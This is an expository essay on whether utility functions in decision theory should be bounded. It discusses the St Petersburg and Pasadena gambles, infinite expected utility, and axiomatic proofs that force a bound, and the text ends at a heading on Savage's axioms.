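# Bounded and Unbounded Utility Functions: The Arguments For and Against Each

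## What it means for a utility function to be bounded

Decision theorists, economists and moral philosophers use utility functions to work out which risks are worth taking. A utility function assigns a number to every way things could turn out. It is bounded if the numbers all lie between two finite limits, and unbounded otherwise. The difference matters when the stakes are very large. If utility has an upper limit, then once things are good enough, no further improvement justifies more than a small extra risk. Without an upper limit, however small the chance of winning, some prize is big enough to make up for it. The argument over which is right goes back to the eighteenth century, when a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff led two Swiss mathematicians, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, to base their calculations on the usefulness of money instead of its amount.

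### How gambles fix utilities

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out in every respect the chooser cares about. For someone who cares only about her savings and her health, an outcome specifies only those two things. A gamble is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as an even chance of ten ducats or nothing. A sure thing is a gamble with only one possible outcome.

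Utilities are assigned to outcomes by comparing gambles. The scale is set by choosing any two outcomes, one better than the other, and giving the worse one (the zero point) utility 0 and the better one (the unit) utility 1. Another outcome then has utility 2 if a half chance of it, with the zero point otherwise, is exactly as good as the unit for sure. It has utility 10 if a one-in-ten chance of it, with the zero point otherwise, is exactly as good as the unit for sure. An outcome worse than the zero point has utility −1 if an even chance between it and the unit is exactly as good as the zero point. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, describes utility as a measure of how much a chance of an outcome contributes to the value of a gamble. For example, a quarter chance of utility 6 contributes as much as a half chance of utility 3.

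The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a half chance of utility 4, a quarter chance of utility 2 and a quarter chance of utility −6 has expected utility 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, so it is as good as a certain outcome with utility 1. Goodsell observes that for gambles with finitely many outcomes, this rule requires only the definition of utility and the assumption that each possible outcome contributes to the total independently of the others. Extending the rule to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires more than this, and most of the problems with unbounded utility come from such gambles.

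The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales. Changing them turns every utility u into au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. If the old utilities all lay between −B and B, the new ones lie between b − aB and b + aB, so the function is still bounded. The reverse change has the same form, so rescaling cannot make an unbounded function bounded either. Rescaling can change the value of the bound, so the claim that utility never exceeds 1,000 has meaning only relative to a zero point and unit. Once those are fixed, it means that a chance of less than one in 1,000 of any outcome, with an outcome of utility 0 otherwise, is worse than an outcome of utility 1 for certain.

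Other transformations can remove or create a bound, but they also change the preferences. Suppose that utilities start at 0 and rise without limit, and replace each u by u/(1 + u). The outcomes keep their order, and every utility is now below 1. Outcomes that had utilities 0, 1 and 2 now have 0, 1/2 and 2/3. An even chance of the best and the worst of these used to be exactly as good as the middle one for sure, but it is now worse, because its expected utility is 1/3 rather than 1/2. Two people can therefore rank every outcome the same way, though one has a bounded utility function and the other does not, and differ only in the risks they would take.

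### Unbounded utility and infinite utility

A utility function is bounded above if some finite number is at least as great as the utility of every outcome, and bounded below if some finite number is no greater than the utility of any outcome. It is bounded if it has both limits and unbounded if it lacks at least one, although every outcome still has a finite utility. Someone might hold, for example, that there is a limit to how good things can get but none to how bad. For convenience, Goodsell works with a stronger form of unboundedness, in which every real number is the utility of some outcome.

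Unbounded utility is easy to confuse with infinite utility. What separates them is the order of "for every" and "there is":

- If utility is unbounded above, then for every probability, however small, there is an outcome such that that chance of it outweighs the unit for sure.
- If some outcome has infinite utility, then there is an outcome such that, for every probability, however small, that chance of it outweighs the unit for sure.

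Suppose that utility equals the number of years in a happy life. A one-in-a-million chance of two million years then has higher expected utility than one year for sure. If the chance is one in a billion, the prize must be more than a billion years. For any probability above zero, some finite lifespan is long enough to make the gamble better than the sure year, but no single finite lifespan is long enough for every such probability, as an outcome of infinite utility would be. Unbounded utility therefore doesn't require any outcome to have infinite utility, so the claim that infinite value is incoherent is not by itself an objection to it.

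### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Most people would value a second million less than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and a utility function with this property is concave, meaning its graph gets flatter as the amount grows. A concave function can still be unbounded, because its graph can keep getting flatter and yet eventually rise above any given level.

| Amount x | Logarithm of x (base 10) | Square root of x | x/(x + 100) |
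|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.9999 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 1 |

On the logarithmic scale, every doubling of the amount adds the same utility, whether from 2 to 4 or from 512 to 1,024, so enough doublings will reach any level of utility. The square root grows faster, since quadrupling the amount doubles the utility. The function in the last column has the form x/(x + k), where k is the amount that gives half the upper bound. Any further gain, however large, can add no more utility than the first k did.

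The last column never reaches 1. More is always better, but each further gain adds less. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* overlooks this when it describes an upper limit on utility as an amount so high that nothing additional adds any value, and then finds it implausible that such an amount exists. That objection applies to a function that rises to a certain point and then goes flat, not to one that keeps rising towards its bound. Someone who believes in a bound is committed to a limit on how much risk further gains could justify, but need not believe in a best possible outcome or in a fortune so large that another ducat is worthless.

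### The St Petersburg gamble

The example that started the debate is simple to state. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2 to the power n, or 2^n: 2 ducats for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n. The expected payoff in ducats is therefore

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

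and this sum grows past every finite number. A player who goes by expected payoff should give any finite sum for one turn. Yet three times in four she will win 4 ducats or less. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox stresses that every prize is finite, and so is whatever the player ends up winning. Only the expectation is infinite.

The St. Petersburg problem was originally about a die. In September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, asked the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort what a player should expect to win if the prize doubles with each throw until a six appears. Their letters are available in English in Bernoulli (2013), *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. Montmort saw no difficulty, but Nicolaus then showed him one. Let x be the value of the game when the first prize is 1. With probability 1/6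 the player wins 1 immediately, and with probability 5/6 she faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4, a negative value even though the player cannot lose. This algebra is valid only if x is finite, and summing the series directly gives infinity.

In a letter of May 1728, Cramer simplified the game by replacing the die with a coin, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half those of the modern version. He suggested that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that beyond 2^24, or 16,777,216 coins, more money made no difference to him. Each of the first 24 possible tosses then adds 1/2 to the game's value, for a total of 12. From the twenty-fifth toss on, every prize counts as 2^24, so the remaining tosses add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which makes 1. The game is therefore worth 13 coins. With the same cap, the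 modern version is worth 25. Raising the cap changes little, since each doubling adds only one coin to the value of the modern game and half a coin to Cramer's.

Cramer did not think the cap was exactly right, because 100 million coins surely give more pleasure than 10 million. In a postscript, he instead set utility equal to the square root of the number of coins. The expected utility of his game is then about 1.7, which is the utility of roughly 2.9 coins.

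Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar idea independently and published it in 1738 in the journal of the Petersburg academy, which gave the gamble its name. In Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation, he assumes that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains yields the logarithm. For a player with no other wealth, the expected utility of the modern game is

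(1/2) log 2 + (1/4) log 4 + (1/8) log 8 + … = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) log 2 = 2 log 2 = log 4,

so the game is worth exactly 4 ducats to her. Daniel used Cramer's prizes, which start at 1, and his own figure is accordingly 2. He put the value of that game at about 3 ducats for someone who owns ten, 4 for someone who owns a hundred and 6 for someone who owns a thousand.

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function has no upper limit, although later writers sometimes credit him with setting one. Goodsell, for example, speaks of following him in positing a finite upper limit. Of the three functions that Bernoulli and Cramer proposed, only Cramer's cap is bounded. The other two give the St. Petersburg gamble a finite expected utility because they flatten fast enough for its particular prizes.

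The Viennese mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes make the expectation infinite again. His essay came out in 1934, though he had essentially finished it by 1923, according to the note in Menger (1979), *The role of uncertainty in economics*. If a first head on toss n multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2^n), where e is about 2.718, the first four multipliers are roughly 7.4, 55, 3,000 and 8.9 million. With logarithmic utility, the gain in utility is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, 2^n, and multiplying it by the probability 1/2^n gives 1. The expected gain is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, this time in utility. Prizes of 4^n have the same effect with Cramer's square root, and any function without a ceiling gives an infinite expected utility if the prizes grow fast enough. A bounded function never does, because an average of numbers that never exceed B never exceeds B. Menger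 concluded that the utility function must be bounded.

Menger's argument depends on the size of the prizes. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, notes that the 1967 English translation misprints them as e^(2n), which would make the expected gain in utility a finite 4. Peters also disputes Menger's conclusion. On Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic scale, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so losing one's whole fortune is infinitely bad. His formula subtracts the utility lost by paying for the ticket from the expected gain, so a player who follows it would never pay their entire wealth, even for Menger's game. Later economists instead take the expected utility of final wealth. Under their rule, a player refuses any price at which the worst outcome would leave them with nothing. Either way, a player with an unbounded utility function declines to play at some finite price,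 and Peters infers that Menger's case for a bound rests on an error.

Peters is right that "any price whatever" overstates the result, and that Menger chose an odd example. Its smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so she risks nothing by staking her fortune on it. But most of the difficulty remains. Take a variant that Peters considers, which pays e^(2^n) ducats whatever the player owns, and suppose she has a fortune of one million. The expected logarithm of her final wealth is infinite even if she stakes the whole million, so under the economists' rule she should do it, although with probability 7/8 she will be left with fewer than 3,000 ducats. Daniel's own formula would have her stake all but her last ducat. It holds that ducat back only because ruin is infinitely bad on the logarithmic scale, not because of anything about the prizes.

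Peters concedes that real people would be unwise to follow the rule literally in such games. He favors the logarithm because it gives the long-run growth rate of a fortune that someone stakes repeatedly, whereas a game like Menger's would come along at most once in a lifetime.

### Whose utility, and by what standard

The early correspondents already mixed up several things that a bound might describe. In July 1728 Nicolaus objected that Cramer had misread ordinary people, who refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose money and never consider whether they could enjoy more than ten million. Cramer answered in September that he had been looking for a reason that would persuade himself, not trying to guess their motives. When Daniel sent his theory to Nicolaus, Nicolaus replied in 1732 that it missed the point, because the problem was to find the price that one player justly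 owes another, regardless of the pleasure either takes in money.

Whether actual people have bounded utilities is a question for psychology. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who called boundedness "more a factual than a logical issue", and replies that some people's desires plainly have no natural stopping point. For example, a man with all the money he can use may still want his friends to be as fortunate as he is, then strangers, then the inhabitants of other planets. But someone can want more without end and still have bounded utility, as the function x/(x + k) shows. The question is hard to settle by observation because any finite record of someone's choices has a largest stake, and the bound, if there is one, may lie far above it.

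Whether rationality requires a bound is a separate question, since people could fail to meet such a requirement. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because the St Petersburg paradox would otherwise arise. On its own, this is a weak reason, because some theorists are willing to accept that consequence of unbounded utility. A stronger argument would derive the bound from principles of choice that seem compelling independently of the paradox.

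Boundedness can also be a claim about the value of outcomes themselves, rather than how much anyone likes them, and Goodsell treats it as an ethical question of this kind. Suppose a future in which humanity flourishes has value one, and a future in which an asteroid kills everyone has value zero. If moral value has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, some possible outcome is so good that one ought to give up a certain flourishing future for that chance of it, and accept the asteroid otherwise. Goodsell admits that this may seem implausible at first, but argues for it, mainly from the value of additional lives. How quickly people tire of money has little bearing on that argument, because a person's own satisfactions may run out long before the number of people whose lives are worth saving does.

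## How unbounded utility makes expected utility infinite or undefined

Menger's method of enlarging the prizes produces a gamble with infinite expected utility for any utility function without an upper limit. For each positive whole number n, the gamble gives probability 1/2^n to an outcome with utility at least 2^n. These probabilities add up to 1, as a gamble requires. The nth outcome adds at least 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows past every finite number, as it does for the St Petersburg gamble.

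The outcomes could be sums of money, long lives or large populations, and the probabilities need not halve each time. Take any infinite list of positive probabilities that add up to 1. If each probability p is paired with an outcome of utility at least 1/p, every term in the expected utility sum is at least 1, so the sum is infinite. If utility has no lower limit, a gamble that assigns probability 1/2^n to an outcome of utility −2^n or worse, for each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., has an expected utility of minus infinity.

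*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) reaches much the same result without adding up infinitely many terms, which suggests that an infinite total is more than a sign that the formula no longer applies. Suppose that the St Petersburg gamble pays in utility, and that a shortened version pays nothing if the first n tosses all land tails. The shortened gamble has finitely many outcomes, and its expected utility is n. The full gamble pays the same if a head comes up within n tosses and more if it doesn't, so it is better by dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Since this argument works for every n, the full gamble is better than getting any finite utility for certain.

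### Sums with no answer, or too many

The running total for the St Petersburg gamble always increases, but when a gamble mixes very good outcomes with very bad ones, the total may never settle on a number, or may settle on one that depends on the order of addition. The gambles below all use a fair coin tossed until it lands heads. In the symmetrical gamble, one extra toss decides whether the player gains or loses the St Petersburg prize.

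| Gamble | Utility if the first head comes on toss 1, 2, 3, 4 | Running total of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Sweetened | 3, 5, 9, 17 | 1.5, 2.75, 3.88, 4.94 |
| Alternating | −2, 4, −8, 16 | −1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Symmetrical | ±2, ±4, ±8, ±16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pasadena | 2, −2, 2.67, −4 | 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58 |

Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, introduced the alternating gamble, which pays (−2)^n. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0. The long-run average of these totals is −1/2, but it depends on the order of the terms. Swapping each loss with the gain after it makes the totals 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which average +1/2. Adding two gains for every loss makes the total grow without limit.

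In the symmetrical gamble, the chance of gaining 2^n is 1/2^(n+1), and so is the chance of losing 2^n. Each possible gain contributes 1/2 to the expected utility, and each possible loss contributes −1/2. The gains add up to infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. The running total in the table is 0 only because it pairs every gain with an equal loss. We could instead approximate the gamble by ignoring very large gains and losses. If we cut off the gains one doubling later than the losses, the expected utility of what remains is 1/2, no matter how late the cut comes. If we cut them off ten doublings later, it is 5. Zero is a natural choice because the gamble is symmetrical, but choosing it for that reason goes beyond the definition of expected utility.

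The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, devised, is more deceptive because its running total does settle down. If the first head comes on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. So the game looks slightly favorable. Now add the same terms in another order, with two losses after each gain:

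1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each gain with the loss right after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series. The total is now about 0.35, although every term still appears once and no prize or probability has changed.

Other orders can produce any total. An order that produces 2 starts with the gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on, until the total passes 2 at the eighth gain. The first loss, 1/2, then brings the total down to about 1.52. More gains follow until the total passes 2 again, then the next loss, and so on. There are always enough gains left to pass 2 again, because the gains alone add up to infinity, just as the losses alone add up to minus infinity. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total converges to 2. Raising the target without limit from round to round sends the total to infinity, and a similar method with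 the losses sends it to minus infinity.

Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the order of the tosses is the natural one to use. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from their paper, someone writes the payoff for each possible result on its own card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, which doesn't change the game. The encyclopedia also describes a version without a coin, in which a dart lands at random on a line. Half the line stands for the first prize, the next quarter for the second, and so on. Someone could cut up the line and rearrange the pieces without changing the chance of any prize.

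Baker thinks instead that decision theory yields too many verdicts on the Pasadena game rather than none, and that its verdicts should depend on the order of a gamble's outcomes. But this makes a gamble's value depend on more than its outcomes and their probabilities, and even with restrictions on the order, Baker still has no value for his own alternating gamble.

The last three gambles in the table have no expected utility because their gains and losses each add up to infinity. The standard mathematical definition adds up the gains and the losses separately, so that their order doesn't matter, and then combines the two totals. If at least one total is finite, the expected utility is a finite number, infinity or minus infinity. If both are infinite, the expected utility is undefined. So this can happen only to someone whose utility has neither a lower nor an upper limit. If no outcome is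 worse than −100, for example, the losses in the alternating gamble can't add up to more than 100, and its expected utility is infinity.

Some of these gambles are plainly better than others, even without an expected utility. Raising every payoff of the Pasadena game by 1 produces what Nover and Hájek call the Altadena game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that Altadena should be preferable, since it turns out better however the coin lands, but that it has no expected utility either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) discusses Terrence Fine's result that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg gambles are consistent with the standard axioms of choice. Someone could therefore satisfy those axioms while valuing Pasadena above Altadena. Ruling this out requires a further principle, such as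 dominance.

### Why "infinity" is a poor substitute for a number

The St Petersburg gamble seems to have an easier remedy, which is to say that its value is infinity. The usual way of doing this adds two symbols, ∞ and −∞, to the real numbers. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying it by a positive number. Goodsell notes that this value does record one fact, that the gamble is better than any finite utility. But it erases nearly every other difference:

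- The sweetened gamble pays 1 more than the St Petersburg gamble whatever happens, yet both have the value ∞.
- A 1 percent chance of the St Petersburg gamble, with nothing otherwise, has the value 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. A 99 percent chance has the same value.
- A one-in-a-million chance of the gamble, with a loss of a billion otherwise, also has the value ∞. By this measure it is as good as the gamble for certain.
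- If the coin lands heads only 40 percent of the time, long runs of tails are more common and the player has a better chance at every large prize. The value is still ∞.

Valuing a 1 percent chance and a 99 percent chance of the gamble equally also conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Both options include a 1 percent chance of the gamble and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the remaining 98 percent, one gives the gamble and the other gives nothing. Since the gamble is better than nothing, the 99 percent chance should be better.

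In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce argued that utilities must be bounded because no gamble can have infinite utility. As Russell and Isaacs describe his argument, if utilities are finite but unbounded, and the chooser has preferences over enough gambles, then some gamble of the St Petersburg kind has infinite utility. But assigning infinite utility to any gamble violates dominance. Suppose that a priceless work of art has utility ∞. A coin toss that wins it on heads and nothing on tails then has utility 1/2 × ∞ = ∞, the same as having the artwork for certain. Yet dominance ranks having it for certain higher, because that is just as good if the coin lands heads and better if it lands tails.

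Russell and Isaacs accept the first step but not the second. They argue that the violation comes from using a number system in which half of ∞ is still ∞, and that a finer number system avoids it. In their example, Maggie might go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and she considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Each gamble is represented by a pair of numbers (q, p), where q is the chance of the aquarium and p is the chance of the park. Maggie prefers whichever gamble has the greater q and looks at p only to break ties. She prefers even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aquarium, (0.001, 0), to the park for certain, (0, 1). But she also prefers a 99 percent chance of the aquarium to a 1 percent chance, and (0.5, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1), so her preferences respect dominance even though she considers one outcome infinitely better than another.

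One could also defend Joyce's second step by appealing to the Archimedean axiom, on which no gamble is so good or so bad that every positive chance of it outweighs an ordinary difference in value. Maggie violates this axiom. Russell and Isaacs deny that rationality requires it, and think theorists adopt it mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. Their reply therefore defeats the argument from dominance, but it won't persuade anyone who finds the Archimedean axiom compelling for other reasons.

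Even with finer infinite values, no outcome is a fair exchange for a ticket to the St Petersburg gamble. If an outcome is no better than some finite utility, the ticket is worth more, by the argument from shortened gambles. If it is better than every finite utility, the ticket is worth less, because the player is sure to win only a finite utility. Russell and Isaacs point out that adding new outcomes, real or ideal, would not help, since the same reasoning applies to each of them. The gamble's value therefore can't equal any outcome's value, which also defeats theories that replace the real numbers with a richer system and use it for both outcomes and gambles.

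Joyce gives a different reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that a wager of infinite utility is better than each of its payoffs, and calls this absurd for people who value wagers only as a means to increase their fortunes. The encyclopedia takes him to mean that a player who pays the fair price is sure to lose by it, and objects that nobody can pay an infinite fee. The objection is sound, because the winnings might exceed any finite fee, but whatever the player wins will be worth less to her than the ticket was before the tosses. We can reach this conclusion by the argument from shortened gambles, without mentioning infinity, so a better number system won't remove it. Russell and Isaacs regard it as the gamble's fundamental peculiarity. They reject preferences that lead to it, but the limit they propose in place of Joyce's bound still permits preferences like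 Maggie's.

### How the trouble spreads to ordinary choices

Even a small chance of a St Petersburg gamble is enough to make an option's expected utility infinite. Suppose that a cup of tea has utility 10 and a cup of coffee 8, and that there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the drinker will receive a St Petersburg ticket, whichever she chooses. The expected utility of tea is then infinite, because a trillionth of ∞ is still ∞. The same is true of coffee, and even of a cup of poison, provided the chance of the ticket remains. This argument comes from Hájek and Smithson, who therefore call the paradox contagious, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

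The Pasadena game causes a worse problem, because any option with a positive chance of leading to it has no expected utility, however pleasant and predictable the option's other outcomes are. The same is true of an option with a tiny chance of the St Petersburg gamble and another tiny chance of its mirror image, in which each prize becomes an equal loss. If drinking tea, coffee and poison each carry such chances, expected utility cannot rank them.

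The drinker could avoid the problem by giving these gambles probability zero, but she would then have to be certain that she will never face one, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. She could also reply that the chance of a ticket is the same for tea and coffee, so it should cancel out. This is sensible, but it departs from the rule of calculating each option's expected utility before comparing them. After that calculation, canceling would mean subtracting ∞ from ∞, which is undefined. Canceling also doesn't help when one drink makes the strange gamble slightly more likely than the other.

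How far the trouble spreads depends on how probability falls as the prizes grow. Suppose that the player doubts whether the bank will pay. If she gives a one-in-a-million chance to its paying whatever it owes, however much that is, each term of the St Petersburg sum shrinks from 1 to one-millionth. The sum is still infinite. But she might reasonably trust the bank less as the debt grows. If the chance that it pays a prize of 2^n is 1/n, the expected utility is

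1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which is still infinite, although it grows so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14.4. If the chance is 1/n², the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total is about 1.64. Goodsell makes the general point against the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who dismissed the gamble because no bank has unlimited funds. The probability of payment can fall toward zero and still leave the expected utility infinite or undefined, provided that it falls slowly enough.

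If the coin is biased even slightly toward heads, the expected utility is finite, although the prizes, and so the utilities, still have no upper limit. Keep the prizes at 2^n, and let h be the chance of heads on each toss. If h is more than 1/2, each term in the sum is smaller than the one before by a fixed proportion, and the expected utility is 2h/(2h − 1). This is 6 for a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, 51 at 51 percent and 501 at 50.1 percent, but it is infinite at 50 percent.

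Unbounded utility is therefore necessary for these problems but not sufficient. A gamble has a finite expected utility exactly when the absolute values of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability, add up to a finite number. A bound on utility guarantees this for every gamble. Without a bound, it holds only if very large gains and losses are improbable enough, and the general recipe always yields possible gambles in which they aren't. Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility and have every option's expected utility finite must argue that no option is such a gamble or gives any positive chance of one.

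## Axioms that force utility to be bounded

Several theorems derive a bound on utility from general principles of choice, without relying on the St Petersburg paradox as an objection. They all build on representation theorems.

A representation theorem derives a person's utility function from her preferences among gambles. It shows that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. She need not know about these numbers. Since her preferences determine whether her utility function is bounded, axioms about preference can settle the question.

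### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s in their book on game theory. They take the probabilities of outcomes as given. In the form that Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, use, the axioms apply to any gambles p, q and r:

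- Completeness: either one of p and q is better than the other, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then any given chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.
- The Archimedean axiom: if p is better than q, and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.

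The Archimedean axiom makes utility measurable. Suppose a patient would rather be cured than stay as she is, and would rather stay as she is than die. An operation would either cure or kill her. Under the axiom, a high enough chance of success makes the operation better than staying as she is, and a low enough chance makes it worse. Some chance in between makes the two options equally good, and that chance fixes the utility of her present condition on a scale from death to cure.

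For gambles with finitely many outcomes, these axioms put no limit on utility. We can assign any finite numbers to outcomes, such as the number of happy years in a life, and rank gambles by expected utility. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It satisfies independence because mixing p and q with r in the same proportion shrinks the difference between their expected utilities without changing which is greater. It also satisfies the Archimedean axiom. If p, q and r have expected utilities of 1,000,000, 1 and 0, then a half chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than q, while a one-in-two-million chance is worse. If p had a higher expected utility, the chance would have to be smaller, but some positive chance would always be small enough.

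The most familiar objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes his example, in which people first choose between $500,000 for sure and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Most people take the sure money in the first case and the larger prize in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 is more than 0.1 times the utility of $2,500,000. The second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function, bounded or unbounded, fits both choices.

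The statistician Leonard Savage made the usual choices when he met this example, but later decided he had made a mistake and reversed the second one. Pawitan and Lee object that the axioms only require the two choices to match, so he could equally well have reversed the first. Since so many people choose as Allais expected, we can learn little about actual preferences from a bound derived from independence. The bound is relevant to what preferences ought to be like, for those who agree with Savage that violating the axiom is a mistake.

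### A proof for gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Suppose the axioms also apply to gambles whose possible outcomes form an infinite list, such as the St Petersburg gamble. Proving that utility is bounded then requires one more principle, a weak form of dominance. Under this principle, a gamble that is sure to yield something better than x is at least as good as getting x for certain, and a gamble that is sure to yield something worse than x is no better than getting x for certain.

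Let b be an outcome with utility 0 and a an outcome with utility 1, and suppose that utility has no upper limit. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Let L be a St Petersburg-style gamble on a list of ever better outcomes, the nth of which has utility at least 2^n. Let L(n) be the shortened version that yields b if the first n tosses all land tails, so that its expected utility is at least n. As before, L is better than every L(n), and so better than every outcome, including a. The weak form of dominance is enough for this: after n tails, L is sure to yield something better than the first outcome on the list, so what remains of L is better than b, and independence then makes L better than L(n).
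2. L is better than a, and a is better than b. By the Archimedean axiom, there is some positive probability, call it β, such that a β chance of L, with b otherwise, is worse than a.
3. By independence, that mixture is better than a β chance of L(n), with b otherwise. But the mixture with L(n) has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least βn. If β is one in a million, this is more than 1 for every n above a million, so the mixture with L(n) is better than a. The mixture with L must then be better than a as well, although step 2 made it worse.

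The argument for a lower limit is symmetric. Let M be a gamble that gives probability 1/2^n to an outcome with utility −2^n or less, and let M(n) be the same gamble except that it yields b after n tails. M is worse than M(n), whose expected utility is at most −n. Since a is better than b and b is better than M, the Archimedean axiom provides a probability γ, less than 1, such that a γ chance of a, with M otherwise, is better than b. But this mixture is worse than the one with M(n), whose expected utility is at most γ − (1 − γ)n. That is negative for large enough n (a million, if γ is 0.999999), so the mixture is also worse than b, which is a contradiction.

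Without dominance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't imply that utility is bounded, even when they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives a counterexample. The outcomes are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a utility equal to itself. He ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. He then gives the value 0 to a carefully chosen set of gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and works out the values of all the others as independence requires. The resulting ranking satisfies all four axioms although utility is unbounded. But some gambles now have the value 0 even though their worst possible outcome has a utility of at least 1. This is a serious drawback, because anyone with these preferences would violate dominance by preferring the worst outcome of such a gamble to the gamble itself.

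In 1954 the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick combined independence and dominance in one stronger axiom. It concerns two lists of gambles, finite or infinite, and a random device that picks the same position on both. If each gamble on the second list is at least as good as its counterpart on the first, and at least one with a positive probability of being picked is better, then it is better to receive a gamble from the second list.

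When both lists have two entries and share the second, the new axiom is the independence axiom. Dominance follows when every entry on the first list is the same outcome x. Together with completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom, the new axiom implies that expected utility correctly ranks all gambles with finitely or countably many outcomes. Utility must then be bounded, because otherwise the gamble L and a version of L with a better first prize would have the same infinite expected utility, although the axiom ranks the second higher. The axiom is a form of the Countable Sure-Thing Principle for gambles with known probabilities. Some philosophers, including Russell and Isaacs, would keep it and give up the Archimedean axiom.

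### A bound from continuity

Mathematicians often replace the Archimedean axiom with a stronger continuity condition. Suppose a sequence of gambles converges to a limit gamble. If every gamble in the sequence is at least as good as some gamble q, the limit must be too, and if none of them is better than q, the limit must not be better either. Here "converges" means that for any bounded continuous function of the outcome, its average value under the gambles in the sequence approaches its average value under the limit. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that if preferences over all probability distributions satisfy this condition, independence, completeness and transitivity, then the expectation of some continuous and bounded utility function represents them.

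Gambles with two outcomes are enough to show why continuity requires an upper bound on utility. In this argument, outcome a is better than outcome b, and utility is scaled so that a has utility 1 and b has utility 0. If utility has no upper limit, then for each n there is a gamble that gives a 1/n chance of an outcome with utility n or more, and b otherwise. Its expected utility is at least 1, so it is at least as good as a. As n increases, the probability of the prize shrinks to zero, and the gambles approach b for certain. By continuity, b must then be at least as good as a, which contradicts the assumption that a is better.

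This proof is much shorter than the last one and uses neither dominance nor any gamble with infinitely many outcomes. But its continuity condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under the Archimedean axiom, a fixed prize stops mattering once its probability is low enough. The continuity condition requires the same of a prize that grows as its probability falls, however fast it grows. Someone who thinks that a big enough prize can make up for any reduction in its probability has no reason to accept that. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński also show that utility can be unbounded if the condition applies only to a smaller class of gambles, with a correspondingly stricter notion of closeness.

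### Savage's seven axioms

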